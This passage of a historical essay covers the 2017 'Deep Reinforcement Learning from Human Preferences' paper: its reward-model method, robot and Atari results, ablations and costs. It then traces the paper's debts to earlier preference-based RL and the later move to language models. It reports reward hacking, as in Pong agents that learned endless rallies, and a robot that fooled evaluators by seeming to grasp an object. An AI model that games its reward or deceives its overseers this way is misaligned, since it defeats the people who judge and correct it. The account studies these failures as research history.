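Because the reward changed during training, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before. These methods shift the policy directly towards actions that led to higher returns. They trained the robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, and the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C). They kept settings that worked well in ordinary RL, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions. They adjusted this bonus because TRPO may explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

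The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, it's a tie, or they can't tell. The program throws away pairs the person couldn't judge.

The first clips come from an untrained policy that moves at random. These early comparisons make up a quarter of the total for the robots and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game. In Atari, the reward model goes through them 200 times before the agent starts learning, because an agent that trusted an untrained model might settle into a bad policy and never recover. After that, the program asks for comparisons less and less often. For the robots, the rate is proportional to

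2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. After 2 million frames, the person answers half as many queries per frame as at the start, and after 6 million a quarter as many. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model early on but also needed fresh answers later, when the agent reached situations that the random policy never had.

### Fitting the reward model

Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers clip 1. Let μ1 and μ2 be the shares of the person's vote that go to each clip: 1 and 0 if they chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The program adjusts the reward model to minimise

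loss = −(sum over all pairs of μ1 × ln P + μ2 × ln(1 − P))

In the earlier example, where P was 0.73, the loss was 0.31 if the person picked clip A and 1.31 if they picked clip B. A tie gives the average of the two, 0.81. The lowest possible loss for a tie is 0.69, at P = 0.5, so training on a tie moves the two sums closer together.

The sums have no discount, so the formula treats a person as indifferent to when something happens within a clip. P depends only on the difference between the sums, so comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards. The program therefore rescales the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread before the agent trains on them.

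Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this basic method. One deals with careless answers to easy pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as almost impossible. The program assumes that 10% of answers are random:

adjusted P = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

For clips A and B, the adjustment lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71. It matters more when the gap between the sums is large, because it keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident. Under the original formula, the loss would be 10, and the algorithm might distort many sensible rewards to reduce it. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3 and would hardly rise if the gap widened.

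The program also trains an ensemble of several reward models, three in most experiments. Each model learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program rescales each model's rewards separately and gives the agent the average.

A neural network can memorise a few hundred answers. To prevent this, the program holds back a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and checks each model's loss on them. It also penalises large weights (ℓ2 regularisation) and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. A higher ratio suggests memorising, so the program increases the penalty. In some tasks, including the Atari games, it also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

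### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differ most. The table gives three made-up pairs, with each model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
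| Agreed toss-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The program would show the disputed pair. It would skip the toss-up, even though nobody can predict the answer, because the models don't disagree about it.

Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. They write that the program would ideally estimate how valuable each answer is likely to be, as APRIL does, but they left that to future work.

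### Hiding the reward and instructing the contractors

To hide the coded reward from the agent, Christiano and colleagues also had to remove indirect signs of it. Atari games show the score on the screen, so they covered it with a black area. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Less obviously, episode endings can reveal information about the reward. If an attempt stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about falling without any feedback. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from feedback, like the rest of the reward. They also removed the robots' penalty for large torques, since a person watching a clip can't see torque.

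Most of the people who compared clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per pair, and a full experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Before comparing Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

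The instructions also defined what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent was good and missing it was bad. The contractors were therefore applying a short description of a known goal, much as TAMER's trainers had. The results don't show what happens when people have to work out what they want for themselves.

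Christiano and colleagues compared training on these human labels with training on synthetic labels, for which a program chose whichever clip had the higher coded reward. They also compared it with ordinary RL that had full access to the coded reward.

### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks included running with two or four legs, swimming, reaching for a dot with an arm, and balancing one or two poles on a cart. With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

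On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. The instructions told the contractors to put standing upright ahead of speed, which proved to be useful guidance for the learner. The coded reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Part of the credit therefore belongs to the people who wrote the instructions, which described the task better than the coded reward did.

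The strangest result was that training on 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than training on the coded reward they came from. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward had a better shape because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In the conference version, they add that differences in reward scale or the entropy bonus might also explain the result. One of the conference's reviewers argued that synthetic labels should do strictly worse, because they contain only part of the information in the coded reward, and that the result deserved a more rigorous analysis.

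Some support for the explanation came from Matthew Rahtz, who independently reproduced parts of the work. He trained a reward model for Pong on synthetic labels, which depend only on points won and lost. Its predicted reward nevertheless seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball. Extra reward for hitting the ball would help an agent early in training, when it rarely wins a point. However, this was Rahtz's impression from watching a graph, and Pong is a different kind of task from the robot tasks.

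The robot results have several weaknesses as evidence about human feedback. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic-feedback and ordinary RL results average five. On Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short. One Hopper contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule, which made progress irregular. The coded rewards were also fairly easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues point out that all eight are simple polynomials of the robot's measurements, so a simpler model could have learned them.

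Single runs are a serious limitation in deep RL because chance has a large effect. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports that when he reran settings that had worked on his simplest test, moving a dot to the middle of a square, only one run in three succeeded. A single human run can therefore show that learning from people is possible, but small differences between results from human and synthetic labels may be due to chance.

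### Seven Atari games

In the Atari experiments, the reward model predicted a reward from the last four frames of the game. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per game and used A2C for both their own method and the comparison with ordinary RL.

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with ordinary RL |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | nearly as good in the end, but slower |
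| Space Invaders, Breakout | never as good, but improved substantially |
| Enduro | hard to learn, as it was for ordinary RL |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels did only about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people make mistakes, different contractors may have judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven speeds. A contractor who answers hundreds of queries in a burst labels many clips from the same stage of training and very few from others.

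The agent failed most clearly at Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks while avoiding enemies. With human labels, it never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout". With synthetic labels, Breakout agents had reached scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

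Human feedback worked best on Enduro, a racing game in which the player earns points by passing other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing, so the agent could start learning much earlier. The agent trained on their feedback beat the one that A2C trained on the game's own score, and Leike and colleagues describe its results as superhuman. Christiano and colleagues note that DQN, another RL algorithm, gets comparable results by learning from the score. Human feedback made up for a weakness of A2C on this game, and again the evidence is a single run.

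In all seven games, an agent could at least stumble on behaviour worth comparing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added harder games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are difficult to find by exploring, an agent that learned only from synthetic comparisons made no progress, because choosing between two clips doesn't help if neither shows anything useful. Ibarz and colleagues, who included three of the 2017 paper's authors, also reran the 2017 set-up on six of the original games with a version of DQN in place of the original RL algorithm. Their results differed significantly from the 2017 ones, so the 2017 scores depended on more than label quality.

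### Backflips and other new behaviours

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three tasks that had no coded reward:

- Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from 900 queries in less than an hour of human time.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, also in under an hour.
- An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 queries. It managed this for much of the time but became confused when the background changed.

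While the person judged clips of the backflip, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI also tried writing a reward for the backflip by hand, which took two hours. The result multiplies the robot's backward spin by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed

where joint effort is the sum of each joint's action times its speed. A robot trained on this formula did perform a backflip, though OpenAI found it much less elegant. A backflip is therefore possible to specify in code. Human feedback took about half the time and looked better, at least to the people who made the comparison.

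These demonstrations are less rigorous than the other experiments. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, so the backflip doesn't show that a contractor could have taught it. They also judged the results themselves, from videos, without a numerical measure.

Rahtz also got the Enduro task to work. He trained an agent to stay alongside other cars in about two and a half hours, although he changed the game so that the weather and background stayed the same. He pointed out that a person ends up labelling clips of almost every position a car can have on the track. The reward model may have memorised these examples, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well it would judge behaviour outside them.

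OpenAI also described a failure caused by evaluators' mistakes. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned to reward the trick. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The fix depended on someone noticing the problem, and more labels from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the trick.

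### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time and trained on synthetic labels:

- choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement
- using one reward model instead of an ensemble
- collecting all the labels at the start of training
- removing the penalty on large weights
- comparing single time steps instead of clips, on the robot tasks only
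- fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons

Collecting all the labels at the start led to poor results. The agent still moves at random at that point, so the labels cover only a small part of what it will later do. The reward model learns part of the true reward, and the agent then maximises that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. An untrained agent constantly misses the ball but rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about scoring them.

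Leike and colleagues call this reward hacking. When feedback stops early, the reward model has to predict rewards for situations that nobody has judged. If its predictions are too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. With continued feedback, a person would see the endless rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent scores. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training.

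The experiment with true totals tested whether comparisons lose useful information. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than totals, probably because the size of the rewards varies a great deal and is hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1, neither was consistently better. Because the totals were exact, the experiment doesn't show how well human ratings would have worked. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores.

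Comparing single time steps did much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. A person also needs some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time needed grows in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest length at which this proportional growth held, and ended up with clips of one to two seconds.

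Choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Later researchers also had trouble with it. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. Rahtz found in early experiments that random choice seemed more likely to succeed. He suggested that the ensemble might draw people's attention to strange clips and away from common situations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still describes disagreement as the most common way to choose queries by uncertainty.

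*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from people with conflicting preferences, reports a modest gain from another measure of uncertainty. Choosing clips at random achieved most of the same performance, and the amount of behaviour in each query mattered significantly more than which clips the program picked. Choosing good questions, on which the university groups had spent much of their effort, turned out to be one of the less important parts in deep RL.

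Rahtz got Pong and Enduro to work without the ensemble, the penalty on large weights, the falling rate of queries or the allowance for random answers. The basic method therefore doesn't need these features, though they may help on harder tasks. Other details matter and are easy to get wrong. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, he describes spending a couple of months on failed runs before he found that he had been rescaling the rewards and images incorrectly. His reward model had predicted preferences accurately throughout, so accuracy on comparisons was not enough to show that an agent could learn from the model.

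### How much people had to watch, and what it cost

Versions of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 abstract give different figures for how much feedback the method needs. The figure is less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment in the preprint and the conference paper, but about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference website and in DeepMind's announcement.

The Atari settings fit the first figure better. A run lasted 50 million time steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. The share is higher for the backflip, where 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes, about 1% of 70 hours.

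Christiano and colleagues claim to have reduced human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. At the same settings, an Atari run amounts to about 926 hours of play, which is months of full-time work. Five hours of labelling is a little under 200 times less, which falls short of three orders of magnitude but is still a large saving.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent for a day cost about $25 in computer time. Collecting 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the labels already cost about as much as the computing, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

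These figures cover one successful run and leave out the work of getting the system to function. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, much of it on debugging and repeated runs. OpenAI made that work easier for others by releasing RL-Teacher, an open-source version with a reward model, a sample agent and a web page for comparing clips. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the system took less than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents.

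## What the 2017 paper inherited and what it added

Most parts of Christiano and colleagues' system had counterparts in earlier university research. The table compares the system with TAMER and three preference-based methods.

| | TAMER | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 to 2014 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | approval or disapproval | comparison with the best attempt so far | comparison of two clips | comparison with the best attempt so far | comparison of two clips |
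| What the person judges | the last few actions | a whole attempt | 10 time steps (300 on the bicycle), same starting state | a whole attempt, up to 500 time steps | one to two seconds, different starting states |
| Reward model | weighted sum of features | weighted sum of features | none; a probability for every policy | weighted sum of features | several deep neural networks, averaged |
| Choice of queries | trainer decides when to respond | expected usefulness of the next attempt | disagreement between policies, or expected change in beliefs | new attempt with the highest predicted score | disagreement between reward models |
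| Training algorithm | none; takes the action with the highest predicted approval | evolutionary search, later also standard RL | none; samples probable policies | relative entropy policy search | TRPO and A2C |
| Hardest task | Tetris | humanoid robot reaching a position | simulated bicycle | two-link robot swinging itself up | Atari games, from the screen image |
| Real people | 9 for Tetris, 19 for Mountain Car | the researchers, with a small wheeled robot | none | none | contractors and the researchers |
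| Stated motive | faster learning, teaching without programming | robots that nobody can score or show what to do | behaviour an expert can recognise but not demonstrate | no hand-coded reward and no model of the environment | goals that are hard to specify, misalignment |

The 2017 system is structurally closest to the 2016 method. Both alternate between refitting a reward for single steps and improving the policy. In their 2017 survey of PbRL, Wirth and colleagues write that TRPO works much like the policy search they used in 2016, but with deep neural networks. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2016 method only in lists of related work and discuss Akrour's and Wilson's methods at more length.

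### Debts to Akrour and Wilson

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as APRIL and Akrour's 2014 program. In the preprint, they explain that they moved from Akrour's continuous tasks, which had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), to simulated robots with dozens. The descriptions of behaviour also grew, from the nine features Akrour's 2014 program used to balance a pole to the four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, that the Atari reward model takes in.

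In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues also describe Akrour's features as hand-coded, a remark they dropped from the conference version. The description is only partly right, since Akrour and colleagues designed APRIL to build its features from the robot's own sensor and motor readings.

Another claim changed between the two versions. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues say they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour but needed less than ten times as much human time, because clips are much quicker to judge than whole attempts. This can only be a rough estimate, because a program did the judging in most of Akrour's experiments. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues claim only that judging whole attempts would take about ten times as long per comparison as judging clips.

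"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" follows Wilson and colleagues in how it asks people for preferences. They had introduced short clips to improve on Akrour's first method, in which attempts had to be long enough to show how often the robot visited each state. They wrote that an expert who watches clips doesn't need to share a language with the agent, and only has to recognise differences in physical performance. The 2017 contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm, were in the same position.

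Wilson's program could place the agent in any state and run two policies from there. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could do this, because in a complex environment the agent could never reach most randomly chosen states. Random values for every pixel, for example, would almost never produce a possible screen of Pong. They therefore cut clips from the states the agent happened to visit. They compare their rule for choosing pairs by disagreement to Daniel's 2014 work on which of a robot's attempts a person should rate.

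TAMER had also learned a reward function from people. Christiano and colleagues list three differences: TAMER's trainers gave ratings, the trainers watched the agent live, and the tasks took orders of magnitude less time to learn. Watching live is the main obstacle to scaling up. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues discuss two other projects, including Pilarski's artificial limb, in which the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback. They considered learning this way infeasible for Atari games.

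The preprint also lists four things that Christiano and colleagues wanted from a method:

1. It should work for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it.
2. People without expertise should be able to teach the agent.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should use little of people's time.

University groups had already pursued most of these aims. Wilson used the first aim to justify comparisons, Knox and Stone wanted people without technical training to teach machines, and Akrour designed APRIL to need fewer rankings. Scaling to large problems was new. Christiano and colleagues present it as their key contribution and say they provide "the first evidence" that such techniques can scale economically to state-of-the-art RL.

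The claim is fair, but the 2017 paper's experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from its own changes. They compared human feedback with synthetic feedback and ordinary RL, but didn't include any earlier preference-based method on the same tasks. It is therefore unclear how well the 2016 method would have done on Atari with only its features replaced by a neural network.

### Three sentences on misalignment

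Christiano and colleagues explain in the introduction that an agent may maximise a simple reward function without doing what people want. They connect this to "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2016 article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* They write that successfully communicating our actual objectives to agents would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

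They return to the subject only in the last sentence of the conclusion, where they hope that learning from preferences will become as easy as learning from a coded reward, so that powerful RL systems can work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

These three sentences contain about 85 words, roughly 2% of the main text of the conference version. The abstract doesn't mention misalignment, and the word "safety" appears only in the title of a cited paper. Christiano and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems* when they describe the Pong agents that kept up endless rallies, but they use the example to argue for continued feedback and draw no conclusion about more capable systems.

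In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues also describe their work as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Russell and three co-authors published in 2016. In that framework, a human and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the human's reward function. In the 2017 system, the human can take part only by stating preferences. The conference version, which has a shorter related-work section, doesn't mention the framework.

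The small amount of text is weak evidence about motive, because Christiano and colleagues wrote hardly any more about the engineering motive. They spend only a few sentences on how hard-to-specify goals limit the impact of deep RL, and most of the paper is about the method and results. Christiano wrote much more in earlier posts about why he wanted to do the work, but someone who read only the paper could easily take it for an ordinary contribution to RL.

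### How the academic survey classified it

Wirth, Akrour and their two co-authors read it in roughly that way. They submitted their survey in December 2016, six months before the preprint appeared, and revised it in November 2017, so they must have added the 2017 paper during revision. Wirth and colleagues sort PbRL methods by what the program learns from comparisons:

- **A policy.** Wilson's method belongs here. So does one by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which ranks policies by showing an expert attempts from two of them at a time. It needs many comparisons because an answer about one pair of policies is no use for another pair.
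- **A preference model**, which predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. The Darmstadt group's policy iteration works this way.
- **A utility function**, which gives behaviour a numerical score. Of the 15 entries in the survey's overview of methods, 11 take this route, including the 2017 paper.

Wirth and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of utility function. A value-based utility measures how good a state is if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. A return-based utility scores a whole attempt, and a reward-based utility scores single steps. When a robot picks up the sponge beside a dirty table, the state has a high value because a clean table should follow, but it may have a low reward because nothing is clean yet. They find reward-based utilities particularly promising, since standard RL algorithms can use them and they don't depend on how the environment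 responds to actions. The 2016 method and the 2017 paper both use reward-based utilities.

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues divide feedback into comparisons of actions, states and trajectories. They note that a comparison of actions or states can be treated as a comparison of very short trajectories. They also count two-second clips as trajectories, so their classification doesn't distinguish clips from whole attempts, a difference Christiano and colleagues had considered notable.

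Wirth and colleagues give the 2017 paper one row in each of three tables, on loss functions, methods and test tasks, and mention it in several short passages. In their overview of methods, only the 2017 and 2016 methods have no special requirement, such as a known model of the environment or a short list of possible actions. They credit the 2017 paper's deep neural network with greatly improving scalability and allowing more expressive utility functions. They describe Atari games and the simulated robots as "more complex toy domains".

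Their main criticism, which they make more than once, is that the method needs a lot of preferences. They report that typical methods solve the standard test problems with 5 to 40, while Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred. The Atari experiments took 5,500. But the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much human time a method takes. If an expert takes a minute to compare two whole attempts, 40 comparisons take 40 minutes. At three to five seconds each, the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot take 35 to 58 minutes. Wirth's own chess program used 2.12 million preferences to get its best results with only 15 features, although the preferences came from existing annotations.

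None of these passages mentions misalignment. Still, Wirth and colleagues list reward hacking first among the problems with coded rewards and cite *Concrete Problems* for it, as Wirth had done in his dissertation two months before the 2017 paper appeared. They seem to have taken a useful example from safety research without adopting its motive. Directly after the list, they discuss reward shaping, which they say had received particular attention in recent years, and they end the survey by hoping that PbRL will make RL usable for people outside science.

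### What the survey left open

Wirth and colleagues end with a long list of unsolved problems. They note that almost every method assumes people can rank any two attempts, and suggest scores with several dimensions for cases where people can't. They also want better ways to explore the environment and the person's preferences at the same time, and to combine comparisons with ratings and demonstrations. The field had no common tests, so even results on the same task usually couldn't be compared.

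The problem on their list closest to safety is avoiding rare but serious failures. A comparison that could prevent an accident should arguably count for more than one about a slightly smoother movement. Suppose a robot's owner makes 99 comparisons about speed and one in which the faster robot breaks a window. A program that weights all 100 equally may get the last one wrong because doing so fits the others better. Wirth and colleagues say that all available methods use equal weights, and suggest much larger weights for comparisons that involve risky behaviour. Christiano and colleagues, despite their interest in safety, also used equal weights.

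### Clips with different starting states

The survey contradicts the 2017 paper on one point. Wirth and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm that can handle preferences between trajectories that start in different states, and they call this an important open problem. Christiano and colleagues report doing this, and note in a footnote to the conference version that their clips "almost never start from the same state".

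Wirth and colleagues may have written the sentence for the 2016 submission and overlooked it when they revised the survey. Or they may have had a stricter standard in mind, because different starting states make a preference ambiguous. Suppose clip A shows a four-legged robot that starts on its back and rolls halfway over, while clip B shows one that starts upright and stumbles without falling. A person will prefer A if they judge how well each robot coped, but B if they judge the situation each robot is in.

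A program that ranks policies by scoring whole attempts can't distinguish a win due to B's policy from one due to its starting state. This is less of a problem for a reward model that scores single steps. If people keep preferring clips like B, the model gives higher scores to being upright, and the RL algorithm finds actions that lead there. But the model may learn to score rolling over more highly than standing if people prefer clips like A, and the agent could then learn to fall down so that it can get up again.

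Wirth and colleagues propose comparing each attempt's score with the score expected from its starting state. Suppose the expected score is 1 for a robot that starts on its back and 5 for one that starts upright. If attempt A starts on its back and scores 3, and attempt B starts upright and scores 4, B has the higher total. But A did 2 better than expected and B did 1 worse, so A would win under this proposal.

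Christiano and colleagues relied on their instructions to contractors instead of making such a correction. The rule about standing upright, for example, would favour clip B. If an Atari agent was already dead when a clip began, contractors could treat the clip as average play. Such rules should make judgements more consistent, but somebody has to think of them for each task.

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "overcomes this difficulty" even when the raters don't understand how it works. Their agents did learn from clips with different starting states. But the researchers never tested the same system on clips with matching starting states, so we can't tell from their results how much the mismatch hurt learning.

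### Deep learning or the safety motive?

Christiano and colleagues attribute most of their technical changes to the complexity of the tasks, which forced them to use different RL algorithms and reward models. They added the ensemble and the parallel processes to cope with deep neural networks, and they cut clips from the agent's ordinary behaviour because they couldn't choose the starting states. Anyone applying PbRL to Atari games would have faced the same problems. Wirth and colleagues themselves suggested using recent advances in deep RL to learn policies that work directly from sensor data.

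Three other features of the paper look more like products of the safety motive, but two had precedents. One is its use of untrained raters. Knox and Stone had recruited people without a computer science background, and Wirth and colleagues list serving non-expert users among the aims of PbRL. Hiring contractors to make thousands of comparisons was new for this kind of method, but it depended more on having a budget than on having a new aim.

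The 2017 paper also shares with earlier work an interest in goals that have no coded reward. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks the "ultimate purpose" of human interaction, and the backflip is their best-known example. Akrour's work with robot swarms started from the same problem, and he and his co-authors had taught a real robot by comparing its attempts. The backflip was much harder to learn, which is again a difference of scale.

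The third feature, the aim of making human oversight affordable, is the best candidate for an effect of the safety motive. The university groups also wanted to save people's time, and usually measured success by how few comparisons a method needed. Christiano and colleagues instead wanted an agent that learned from people to do nearly as well as one with full access to the coded reward, while keeping the cost of human time reasonable next to the cost of computing. This matches Christiano's January 2017 aim of an aligned counterpart to every AI system, nearly as efficient as the original. The vocabulary also fits this aim. Akrour, Wilson and Wirth call the person an expert, while Christiano and colleagues write of a "human overseer" and "the cost of human oversight", terms that recall Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's 2014 example.

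An engineer with no interest in safety could have set the same standard, since a method that works as well as a coded reward would be useful for any task that lacks one. But someone who mainly wanted better game-playing agents would have had little reason to hide the score from them. Knox and Stone had combined human feedback with coded reward to get better agents. The safety motive probably influenced Christiano and colleagues' choice of problem and their definition of success more than the way they built the system.

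The design also omits the second program and the assistants that would help a human operator find faults, the part of Christiano's earlier proposals that owed most to concern about advanced AI. The reward model allows for evaluators' random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But when the robot only appeared to grasp an object, its evaluators erred in the same direction each time, and their errors raised its reward.

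## From game clips to language models, 2016 to 2022

By his own later account, Christiano planned to move quickly from games to language, with the 2017 method working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification built around the end of that year. He thought language was the most important area for studying both human feedback and alignment. University researchers in translation and summarisation had a more immediate reason to want human judgements of text, because the formulas they used to score their systems' output were poor substitutes for those judgements.

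### A failed prototype and more Atari

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTM language models. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, and they didn't yet have transformers, the kind of network that later language models use.

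Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, or train existing models further for a particular purpose. The team had to build much of its software while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the model it would use. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first results. Christiano estimates that his original schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

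Meanwhile, Irving, Amodei and four DeepMind researchers, including Ibarz, kept working on Atari. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that explores at random shows people too little variety, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They therefore added demonstrations, so the agent first imitated recordings of a human player, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons. In one variant, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as better each time.

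Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and were superhuman in two. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the human player was relatively weak. In Private Eye, the comparisons usually made the agent worse than one trained only by imitation. A program made the comparisons in most of these experiments. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in the same order, first on demonstrations and then on comparisons.

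### Translation and summarisation at universities

Language researchers were already using RL. The reward was usually a formula such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with one that a person wrote. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both formulas need a human-written reference for every text, and both give a good sentence a lower score if its words differ from the reference.

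Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer and Stefan Riezler instead worked on training translation systems from bandit feedback. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, the system produces one translation and receives a score for it, without seeing the correct translation or the scores other translations would have received. A reader's score of two out of five indicates that something is wrong with the translation but doesn't identify the error. This feedback is closer to TAMER's approval key than to the 2017 paper's comparisons.

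Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber used simulated feedback in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). According to Ziegler and colleagues, the reward was a BLEU score distorted with several models of human error. Such a test can show whether learning still works when raters are unreliable, but not whether real raters err in the ways the researchers assumed. The preprint appeared in July 2017, a month after the human-preferences preprint, so the work is very unlikely to have begun as a response to that paper.

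Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Riezler then used real judgements in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Ziegler and colleagues count this among the experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, and describe the method as off-policy reward learning. In off-policy learning, the system can learn from judgements of text it didn't produce, so people don't have to rate its output while it trains. Carolin Lawrence and Riezler also used human bandit feedback in 2018 to improve a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal query. Both papers came out more than a year before OpenAI's first results using human feedback with language models.

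Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych began applying preferences to summarisation in 2018 at TU Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Wirth had worked on PbRL. Ziegler and colleagues describe the Darmstadt group's *Preference-Based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) as an interactive tool that learns a reward for one article at a time. Such a reward can fit what one reader wants from one text, but the next article needs new judgements. OpenAI wanted a single reward model that would work for any article.

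The three Darmstadt researchers then joined Florian Böhm and others on *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which did have a general reward model. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), Böhm's group fitted a reward function to human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and used RL to train a summariser on it. People preferred its summaries to those of a summariser trained on ROUGE. This is RLHF on text with real human feedback, although it used ratings instead of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues, whose laboratory also trained a summariser on a learned model of human judgement in 2019, call it concurrent work. They say that Böhm's group investigated the learned reward and policy in more detail, while their own work covered more tasks, with more data and larger models.

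### Picking the best of four

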